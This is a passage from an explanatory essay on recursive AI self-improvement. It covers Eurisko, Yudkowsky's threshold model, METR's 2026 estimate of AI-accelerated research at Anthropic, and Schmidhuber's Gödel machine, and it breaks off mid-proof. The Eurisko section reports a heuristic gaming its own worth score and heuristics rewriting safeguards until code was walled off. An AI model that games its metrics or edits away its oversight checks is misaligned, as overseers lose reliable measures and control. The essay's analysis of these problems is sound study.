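So Lenat gradually divided the heuristics into dozens of labelled "slots". One slot might hold a quick test of whether the heuristic could be relevant, another a slower, more careful test, and another the instructions for defining new concepts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. The program could also use the labels to identify roughly what each piece was for, so its changes began to make sense again. Yudkowsky later wanted a seed AI's code to come with an explanation of its purpose, and the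 labelled slots were a modest version of this.

### Rules that work on rules

Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, such as prime numbers and spaceships. Any heuristic for generalizing concepts could therefore also generalize heuristics, and Lenat saw no need for a separate class of heuristics about heuristics.

Yudkowsky illustrated this in 1999 with two heuristics, "Investigate extreme cases" and "Examine nearby cases". If a program is designing a ship whose armour can range from 0 to 100, the first heuristic would have it try 0 and 100. The second would normally have it take a promising design and try similar ones, but here the program applies it to the first heuristic. Changing "extreme" to "close to extreme" produces a new heuristic, "Investigate cases close to extremes", which would have the program try perhaps 5 and 95. This might work much better if full armour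 leaves no room for engines. The program can then apply other heuristics to the new one, or apply the new one to them.

The example slightly simplifies what Lenat reported. Eurisko did arrive at a rule that nearly extreme designs are usually best, but it generalized this from the results of simulated battles. In Lenat's own example of one rule changing another, the change was a mistake. A heuristic labelled H12 had often been useful, so another heuristic proposed generalizing it. H12's quick relevance test required several conditions to hold at once, and Eurisko changed the AND between them to OR. The altered rule passed this test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It tracked how these performed, and one that survived was never to replace AND with OR in a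 rule's conditions. Eurisko had learned something about how to modify itself, which is the kind of gain the feedback premise requires.

### Fleets and circuits

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and the choice of ships mattered far more than tactics. Lenat entered the program's fleet in the 1981 national tournament and won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

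Lenat started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program varied the design, simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each, and looked for differences between winners and losers that it could turn into design rules. After about 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle against 20 large ships, Eurisko's side lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. That left 81 ships against 15, and the remaining enemy ships were destroyed within a few more exchanges.

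Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough. It also found that one tiny, agile ship was almost impossible to hit. If a battle went badly, that ship could keep fighting for as long as the rest of the fleet needed for repairs.

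The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of these designs illegal or useless. But most of Eurisko's general rules about the game still held. Eurisko used its rule about near-extremes to design a ship with almost no defences, which became an important part of the new fleet, and Eurisko won again. This is the best evidence for feedback among Eurisko's results, because a rule it found one year made it a better designer the next.

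Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the first victory and Eurisko with about 40%. He checked its results every morning, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. In his judgement, neither could have won alone, and nearly all the innovative designs came from the program. The percentages are his guess, but he clearly did much of the selection that a self-improving program would have to do for itself.

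Human help also mattered when Eurisko designed circuits. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes this work. Eurisko combined regions of semiconductor into three-dimensional devices, worked out how each would behave, and checked whether the behaviour was useful. It quickly reinvented the MOSFET, the standard transistor in computer chips. Gibbons, an electronics expert at Stanford, then decided that the program was working at too low a level of detail, so the team had it combine paths for electric current instead. It soon produced a simple new device that computed two logical functions at once. By Lenat's account, about one in 500 of the plausible candidates was interesting. Heuristics guided Eurisko through these candidates, but a person made the change of approach that led to its best result.

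### When Eurisko edited itself

Eurisko could inspect and change parts of its own Lisp code as well as its heuristics. Lisp has a test called EQUAL, which checks whether two things have the same contents, and a faster one called EQ, which checks whether they are the same item in memory. Eurisko found that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and tried replacing EQUAL with EQ throughout its code. This occasionally improved the program, but most of the replacements were bugs because the code in those places needed to compare contents. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop in an editable form so that Eurisko could improve it, but every attempt introduced bugs. He put this down partly to Eurisko's poor grasp of programming.

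A stranger problem came from the way Eurisko scored its own heuristics. Each had a "worth" of up to 1,000, based on how useful it had been. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement and could not at first see what it did so well. He then found that whenever the program made a conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

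Lenat had difficulty preventing this because the heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote into the program. He eventually moved a small amount of code into a layer that Eurisko could not modify. Eurisko needed this restriction to improve at all, because full access to its own code had made its measure of improvement unreliable. Some recent programs that edit their own code have had similar problems with their scores.

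Another heuristic called for the deletion of every heuristic that the machine had created. Luckily, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

### Why progress ran down

Eurisko's work in mathematics was more typical than its victories at Traveller. In about 500 hours it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. But it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

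Lenat's general explanation was that a program has to store its ideas in a form that suits the changes it makes to them. As the ideas become more complicated, the program needs new kinds of slot to keep each piece of code short, or it will become less productive, as AM did. Eurisko created some of these slots itself, about one for every seven new heuristics. For example, when its list of parts for circuits became too long, it replaced the list with separate slots for gates, wires and so on. Lenat thought this was one of the most important things Eurisko could do in the long run, but it happened rarely.

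Haase argued instead that discovery stops when a program cannot use its new concepts to make more of them. His example is AM's step from lists to numbers. AM had one test for whether two lists were equal and another for whether they had the same length. A procedure called CANONIZE looked for a standard form in which all lists of the same length would be equal, and found one by replacing every item with the letter T. A list of a cat, a dog and a fish became T, T, T. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication for them. But CANONIZE, which had made AM's most important step, never ran again, because it worked by recognizing simple changes to the structure of lists, and a row of identical Ts had no structure left for it to use.

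AM may also have understood less than the name "Numbers" suggests. It would have run exactly the same if Lenat had used the name "Rows" instead, much like the old-fashioned program with a symbol named "hamburger". Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of a wider problem in AI research, that people built impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance, and thought that made it a poor foundation for later work. Lenat accepted much of the criticism. He granted, for instance, that the 243 published heuristics corresponded to only about 150 in the program, some of them very large.

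In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown developed Lenat's explanation about form and asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. If Lisp made good mathematical ideas easy to find, some of the credit for AM's discoveries belongs to the people who designed Lisp. The worry for a seed AI is that its early gains may come from its programmers' good choice of notation, and may end once it has found the improvements that notation makes easy to find.

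None of these explanations is certain. In 1987 Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and why it stopped. Haase's rebuilding of the programs was a partial exception. In 1998 Yudkowsky offered another explanation, that Eurisko could not program new domains for itself. He took this as a precedent for his view that an AI gets stuck until it understands architecture. Lenat had to enter 146 concepts by hand before Eurisko could play Traveller. According to LessWrong, this need for new material in every subject led him to start Cyc, which implies that Eurisko mainly lacked knowledge rather than a better design.

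### The charge of circularity

In the summer of 1999 Emlyn O'Regan, a member of the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, raised a more basic doubt. An AI that optimizes itself needs some definition of "optimal", and O'Regan thought this had to come from outside the code. Optimizing code to become better at optimizing code seemed circular and empty to him.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounds empty only because the description is so general. He expected skill at optimizing code to come from many modules, each with its own subproblems and measures of success. For instance, the programmers could judge the module for causal analysis by how quickly and accurately it traces a crash to the faulty line. That measure is defined without reference to self-improvement, and a better tracer would help with many other tasks. He pointed to Eurisko, whose heuristics improved one another and also got better at other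 problems.

In self-improvement, the current version of a program makes a change, tests it, and then runs with the change in place. The program doesn't have to assume its own conclusion, as a circular argument does, so the charge that the idea is empty fails. Eurisko's H12 and the rule that came out of its failure are a small real example.

Yudkowsky went further and claimed that an AI would need no other kinds of problem, because the subproblems of self-optimization would be varied enough. Other subjects would mainly supply it with analogies. Eurisko gives this claim little support. Lenat found that testing a heuristic could require the program to create and test a dozen concepts in some ordinary subject. Eurisko's greatest success was in a game where the winning fleet was decided by rules the program could not change. When it judged heuristics by records it could alter, the heuristic H59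 got nearly the highest score. So O'Regan was right that a self-improving program needs some standard it can't simply rewrite, even though the process isn't circular.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Some researchers went further than O'Regan and concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, calling the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traced this view to half a century of disappointments. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, and the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found AI as a field, listed self-improvement among their topics. Later programs either learned from experience but only within a fixed area, or were general but learned only when people programmed them. Critics most often cited AM and Eurisko, which Hall found ironic because these two programs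 had come closest to succeeding.

"Fallacy" is too strong a word for a conclusion that rests on failed attempts. Eurisko ran on small computers and had limited programming ability, so we can't infer from it what a better program would do. It is still evidence against assuming that feedback, once it starts, will continue. Eurisko improved its own rules several times, which helped it win, but the gains did not build on one another for long. Whether they can in a better system depends on how far each round of improvement makes further improvements possible.

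Hall also considered a more principled objection, that no practical learner could keep improving in every direction. To learn quickly, a system has to favour some kinds of guess over others, and those preferences will mislead it in some subjects. The faster it learns in one area, the less general it is likely to be.

Hall answered that a group can escape a limit that traps its individual members. Scientists often hold on to a mistaken approach for life, but others try different ones, and eventually somebody finds one that works. Hall could see no upper bound on what science as a whole might learn. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it. He made a similar argument from evolution, which, like AM, searches for new structures by building on old ones. If such a search always stalled, he argued, evolution should have stopped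 at single-celled life.

These examples are evidence against the claim that open-ended progress is impossible, but neither is strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. Science is part of human culture, which he considered only weakly self-improving. A few centuries of progress without an obvious limit also don't prove that no limit exists.

Hall thought a takeoff would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, not just a single machine of ordinary human ability. Developing theories and putting them into practice would take time, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than some people feared. He also expected the earliest human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed areas of AI. Language models have since proved him wrong about programming. That removes one of his reasons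 for expecting a slow start, but a community of artificial scientists would still have to wait for its experiments.

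## The threshold where self-improvement sustains itself

Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stopped finding useful changes. According to the threshold premise, a sufficiently capable program would keep improving, because each round of improvement would lead to another without a programmer's help. In 1998 Yudkowsky tried to state the condition for this with a few simple quantities.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

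Yudkowsky described a seed AI's progress in terms of its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing power available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of that power. A more intelligent AI can optimize its own code better, which raises its efficiency. Power stays roughly fixed at first, even if the AI has the whole internet to run on, so early progress has to come from the loop between intelligence and efficiency.

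Suppose an AI gains one point of intelligence on some scale. The extra point lets it find changes that make its code 2% more efficient, and each 1% of efficiency adds 0.4 points of intelligence. The AI gains another 0.8 points, then 0.64, and so on. Each gain is 80% of the one before, so progress soon fades. Yudkowsky said that an AI in this position had "bottlenecked". At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence produces enough added efficiency to yield an equal or greater gain, "or at any rate an increment that sustains the reaction".

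He described a bottleneck as the place where extra intelligence stops adding much efficiency. But the condition concerns the whole loop, so the two rates have to be multiplied. If each point of intelligence adds 2% efficiency and each 1% of efficiency adds 0.4 points, the product is 0.8. A superb optimizer might get 10% more efficiency from each point and still stall if each 1% added only 0.05 points, because the product would be 0.5. Chess programs have a similar problem because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move, so a program that runs twice as fast can look only slightly further ahead.

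Yudkowsky also defined a later Singularity Point, at which the AI is intelligent enough to increase its power as well, for instance by designing better circuits. He left open whether the process would continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or stop at a level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

The model implies that a badly written seed AI might take off more dramatically than a well-written one. Suppose the programmers' design is so wasteful that a crude AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it becomes as efficient as the brain, it can maintain its old intelligence with 1% of that power and use the other 99% to become more intelligent. Suppose instead that the programmers are so good that the AI reaches human ability on a tenth of a brain's power. It might have no spare power and no way to improve on its makers' code, and so stay at human level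 for years until faster computers are available. Yudkowsky thought ten years was the longest this could last.

### How small differences in feedback add up

Let *k* be the further gain that each gain of 1 triggers. In the example above, *k* is 0.8. If *k* stays constant, an initial gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …. When *k* is below 1, this total approaches 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

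| k | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.51 | 9.95 |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 15.94 | 1,164 |

The totals for 0.9 and 1.1 differ enormously by round fifty, but after three rounds they are only 2.71 and 3.31. Nobody can measure intelligence precisely enough to be confident of a difference that small. A few impressive rounds of self-improvement are therefore weak evidence that the process will keep going.

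In practice, k would probably change as the AI improved. It might start at 1.5, because the first improvements make many others possible, and then fall by 0.1 each round as the good ideas run out. The gains would grow for five rounds and then shrink, totaling about 27. Self-improvement would eventually stop despite starting above the threshold, but the total would still be more than twice what the AI would gain with k fixed at 0.9.

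The length of each round matters too. Suppose k is 1.1, the first round takes a year, and every later round takes 20% longer than the one before. Ten rounds then take about 26 years. The improvement never ends, but it keeps slowing, and an observer might reasonably call it stagnation. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. On paper, such a process could "reach infinity" in a finite time, though some physical limit would stop it first.

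### More's doubt about the human level

Max More was certain that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow immediately. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and strengthened it. He observed that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence. That might be a coincidence, or it might be where every mind gets stuck, so anyone guessing where AIs will stop improving "could do worse than to guess 'the same place as all the other sentients'". The objection was also supported by his own principle that evolution should already have made any simple change that would greatly improve human intelligence without a drawback.

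His main reply was that genes, not human intelligence, direct the wiring of the human brain, so a person who thinks better doesn't grow a better-designed brain. There is therefore no loop in which k could have fallen below 1, and the similarity of human minds isn't evidence of where such a loop would stall. Evolution also faced limits on brain growth that don't apply to software. Extra neurons need food, for example, and the brain already uses about 20% of the body's energy.

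Yudkowsky also argued that an AI with every human mental ability would already be well past human level, because it could combine those abilities with a computer's speed. He imagined Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have checked a million moves.

In 2002 he added an argument from coincidence. Humans are the first species intelligent enough to develop a fast-growing culture and ask these questions, so it would be strange if they had also reached the upper limit of intelligence for any kind of mind.

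These replies work well against a universal limit at the human level, but less well against a limit that comes from how people build a particular AI. A language model learns largely from human writing, so it would be no great coincidence if it slowed down near the level of the people who wrote it. However, today's models already beat skilled people at some AI research tasks, such as speeding up training code, so any such limit does not apply to every task.

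Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, predicted a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human intelligence and pass it rapidly, though he conceded several times that More could be right. So far, language models have overtaken people at different tasks in different years, with no obvious stall or single snap, which fits neither Yudkowsky's prediction nor what More suspected.

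### Weak and strong self-improvement

Replying to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that it is unsafe to assume a seed AI will improve along a curve similar to that of human knowledge, which has grown at an accelerating rate for thousands of years.

He counted both human culture and the evolution of human ancestors as only weakly self-improving. Each new adaptation made others possible, but evolution kept working by the same blind trial and error. In both cases, content accumulates while the process that improves it stays the same, whereas a seed AI's gains would also improve that process.

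Weak self-improvement is like a savings account with a fixed interest rate, where the balance grows exponentially. In strong self-improvement, the interest rate rises with the balance, which could eventually make growth much faster than exponential. But the rate starts close to zero, so growth could also be much slower for a long time, as Yudkowsky warned.

Goertzel had distinguished a brain that learns new ways of learning, one that can adjust its neurons and the chemicals between them, and one that can rebuild itself at the molecular level. Yudkowsky counted only the first, the ordinary learning that human brains do, as weak self-improvement. He compared the second to a program that deliberately changes the contents of its mind, and the third to one that deliberately changes its source code.

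AI companies fall somewhere between weak and strong self-improvement. The improver is a company's staff together with its models. The staff's brains stay the same, but the company replaces its models with better ones every few months. The more of the research the models do, the stronger the self-improvement becomes.

### From architecture to an unknown threshold

In 1998 Yudkowsky had guessed that an AI would cross the threshold when it came to understand its own architecture. If that were true, a lack of self-understanding would be the last obstacle to self-sustaining improvement.

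By 2002 he had separated the stages of understanding code from the stages of recursive self-improvement, so an AI could in principle be far along one list and not the other. In the first stage of self-improvement, an AI has a fixed set of routines and stops when it has used them up, as an optimizing compiler does. Next it can search for improvements, but steady progress takes exponentially more computing power. Later it can always see plenty of small improvements, though only its programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. At the last stage, the AI's own work also sometimes makes it intelligent enough to see new kinds.

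Yudkowsky explained the next stage, open-ended self-improvement, with a ladder. An AI on one rung can see a certain number of possible improvements. The process continues if making all of them lifts the AI to the next rung, where it can see new ones. He also compared the process to a row of dominoes. To predict how far a falling domino's effects will spread, one has to know how the others are arranged, not just how heavy it is.

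Both comparisons describe k well but don't help estimate its value. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast progress would be after that. He warned against assuming that the point must be very high, since evolution had produced general intelligence without having any intelligence itself.

This retreat weakens the special role of self-understanding. An AI that understands its own architecture can find better changes to make, which raises k. But k could still be below 1 if good changes are rare or add little, and it could exceed 1 in an AI that finds most of its changes by testing. Self-understanding is then one of several things that affect the feedback, and the 2002 paper didn't have the evidence to show whether it is the most important one.

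### Later work on the returns

The philosopher David Chalmers identified the same weak point in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His version of Good's argument relies on a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggested that opponents should attack this thesis, which might fail if a 10% increase in intelligence led to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case k is 0.5, and the AI would end up only a little over 20% more intelligent than it began.

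Chalmers thought the opposite more likely, and pointed out that small differences in design ability can have huge results. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, but he helped invent the computer. This is a good reason to think that a little more intelligence can lead to much better designs. However, self-improvement also requires those designs to make the designer more intelligent, which Turing's did not do.

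In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a mind gets by using its ability to improve its own hardware or algorithms. He pointed to human ancestors, whose brains grew to more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years. He saw no sign that each step took evolution much longer than the one before, and argued that brain growth should have slowed if better minds quickly became harder to build.

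But evolution is a fixed improver, so this evidence comes from weak self-improvement. It suggests that steady effort could keep producing better minds for quite a while, at least up to the human level, but it can't show how much a better mind would add to that effort. Yudkowsky treated how large those returns would be as an open research problem. The economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent, doubted that a single machine could gain so much from a few insights about its own design.

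Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is high when a lot of effort produces little improvement. Bostrom also defined a crossover, the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself rather than from the people working on it.

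The crossover is different from the self-sustaining threshold, so we can't infer whether k is above 1 from the share of research that an AI does. An AI could do all the research on its successors and still run out of improvements if recalcitrance rises faster than the AI's own effort. It could also pass the threshold before the crossover, when it still contributes little compared with thousands of human researchers but its contribution would continue to grow without them.

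In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, tried to estimate the returns to AI software research. Its measure, *r*, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research it does, and *r* determines whether progress accelerates.

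If r is 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency requires the total research effort to grow 1.78-fold. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89, times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, the total effort has to grow 2.38-fold, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Progress in this model continues even when r is below 1, but it keeps getting slower. It speeds up by itself only when r is above 1.

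In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2 for r, just above the threshold, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the one before, and at the top it would take about 40% less time. The estimate also comes from a period when people did the research, and it is weak evidence of whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back much faster researchers.

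### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Better evidence came in November 2026, when the evaluation nonprofit METR published its assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

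The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

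METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the threshold, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasons for it.

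Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company told prospective investors in a filing that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later, an amended version of the filing stated that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on its observations of existing models.

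Under the policy, a company can meet the threshold if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one, as long as AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. Expectations are useful because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. However, the filing gives no details of the forecast, such as the models it covers or the size and timing of the expected speed-up.

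The evidence from earlier models was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

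### Acceleration with people still involved

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast progress is. Progress could double in pace and still fall short of the seed AI threshold, which requires that it continue without people.

Suppose human researchers contribute a gain of 1 every month, and k is 0.5. The AI adds 0.5 to each contribution the following month, 0.25 the month after, and so on, for a total that approaches 2. Progress eventually levels off at about 2 a month, twice what the researchers would achieve alone. If they then stop contributing, the gain falls to about 1 the next month and 0.5 the month after, and progress soon dies out.

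In this simplified picture, a k of 0.5 would produce METR's doubling. If only 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, k is 0.4. Even progress ten times as fast as normal would require a k of only 0.9, which is below the threshold.

Physicists saw the same effect when Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, and each can split an atom and release more. As the team added layers of uranium and graphite, their instruments counted more and more neutrons, long before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction. They knew from theory that the count would climb steeply as k approached 1, so they could predict roughly which layer would be enough. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI research, but the example suggests that if human effort stays about the same while the acceleration keeps growing, from twofold to fourfold to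 tenfold, k is getting closer to 1.

People still make contributions at Anthropic that AI can't replace. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". This resembles the stage on Yudkowsky's list at which an AI can make many improvements but depends on its programmers to open up new kinds. A model would also reach the threshold in Anthropic's policy if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That would be much closer to what the seed AI argument requires, and in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing this. In June, Anthropic had defined recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and had written that "we are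 not there yet".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks the acceleration is more alarming than a doubling sounds. Cotra works backwards from it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If better methods account for between half and two-thirds of normal progress, and growth in computing power stays the same, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
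2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a standard economic model, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. To keep up the new pace after several months, they need even more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

The last step restates Yudkowsky's ladder in economic terms. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to supply the extra labour, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace. If each new model adds more help than is needed to offset the growing difficulty of the research, progress will accelerate again. If it adds less, progress will slow down, even though the models are still improving.

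Cotra considers continued acceleration a reasonable default, and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's failure to find a bottleneck supports the expectation of continued acceleration, and recent forecasts have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In the simplified picture, that means a k of roughly 0.13 to 0.23, and METR's estimate implies about twice the higher figure. The feedback seems to be strengthening faster than expected, but one year of data is very little to project a curve from, and the totals for k values of 0.9 and 1.1 look similar at first.

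## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

A self-improving program needs a way to check whether its changes are improvements. Most of Eurisko's edits to its own code were bugs, and AI companies test a change by training a model and measuring its performance. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed a stricter rule in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

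Schmidhuber revised the paper until 2006. In a journal version (Schmidhuber, 2009), he called the design an "ultimate" cognitive system. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he presents it as a formal version, "in a certain sense", of Good's 1965 remarks on an intelligence explosion.

### Proofs and expected utility

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise notation. Each statement either is an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, one rule derives "the lamp is lit" from "the switch is on" and "if the switch is on, the lamp is lit". A very simple program can check a proof line by line, but finding a proof can be extremely hard.

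Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome meets the machine's goal. Expected utility is the average utility of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If an action has a 90% chance of earning 10 points and otherwise earns nothing, its expected utility is 9. Schmidhuber usually defines utility as the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.

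### How the machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share one computer. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The searcher looks for useful rewrites of the solver, of itself, or of both. It reasons from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the computer's memory;
- the rewards and costs, including the time each instruction takes;
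- the environment, as far as the programmers know how it behaves;
- ordinary mathematics, including probability;
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own program;
- the goal, in the form of a utility function.

Kleene's recursion theorem allows the program to contain a full description of itself. The search then goes as follows.

1. The searcher runs a short program called a proof technique, which can read the machine's memory. The proof technique writes a candidate rewrite and builds a proof one line at a time. It can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule, or recording what some part of the memory currently contains, so it cannot slip in an invalid step.
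2. A checking routine tests whether the last line is a *target theorem*. This states that, at a particular time *t*₁, switching to the candidate has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present program, which would keep searching.
3. If *t*₁ is still in the future, the machine waits until then and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may replace the solver, the searcher and even the axioms. It cannot touch the clock or the input channel.

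The target theorem is *U*(switch at *t*₁) > *U*(continue at *t*₁), where *U* is expected utility. The theorem must include a time because checking a proof and switching programs both take time, and a change that is worthwhile now may not be later.

The machine may also change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is better according to the present one. This prevents the kind of score inflation seen with Eurisko's heuristic H59, because a rewrite that only assigned the machine enormous rewards would have no value under the old utility function.

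### What "globally optimal" means

Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 10 points and would find one worth 100 tomorrow if it kept searching. If the first rewrite would delete the searcher, continuing is better, so the target theorem is false. If the first rewrite leaves the searcher intact, the machine may be able to make both rewrites. The value of continuing therefore takes into account every rewrite that the present program would go on to find. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this. It states that when the machine switches after proving a target theorem, switching is better than waiting for the searcher to produce any alternative.

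The theorem is narrower than its name suggests, because it compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would do next, not with the best program anyone could write. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful.

Schmidhuber assumes that someone can write the goal as a formal utility function and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including a target theorem for a rewrite that wipes the machine's memory. But consistent axioms can still be false, and for the switch to be the better choice in reality, they must be true of the actual computer and its surroundings.

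A proof also has to cover later rewrites, since a change that looks good now might lead to a disastrous one later. This requirement makes the proofs very hard to find, but Schmidhuber counted it among the design's main attractions, because one proof deals with learning, learning to learn, and all the higher levels that researchers had worried about.

### A toy case

Suppose the solver must call one routine 1,000 more times to finish its current job. The routine adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. A candidate rewrite uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 instead. For *n* = 4, both give 10. Every call in this job has *n* = 1,000, so the original routine takes 3,000 steps per call and the formula takes 10 steps. The machine's reward is 1/*t* if it finishes the job at time *t*, and its searcher will pause until the job is done.

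To reach the target theorem, the machine has to prove four things.

1. **The answers are the same.** For *n* = 1, both methods give 1. If the formula is right for some *n*, then adding the next number gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1), which equals (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, so the formula is right for *n* + 1 too. It is therefore right for every *n*, at least in mathematics. On a 64-bit processor, the two routines give different answers once *n* reaches 2³², about 4.3 billion. The sum still fits in the processor's registers at that size, but the product that the formula computes before halving does not. The machine must also prove that this job never uses such a large number.
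2. **The new routine is faster.** The hardware axioms let the machine count the steps, and it saves 2,990 per call.
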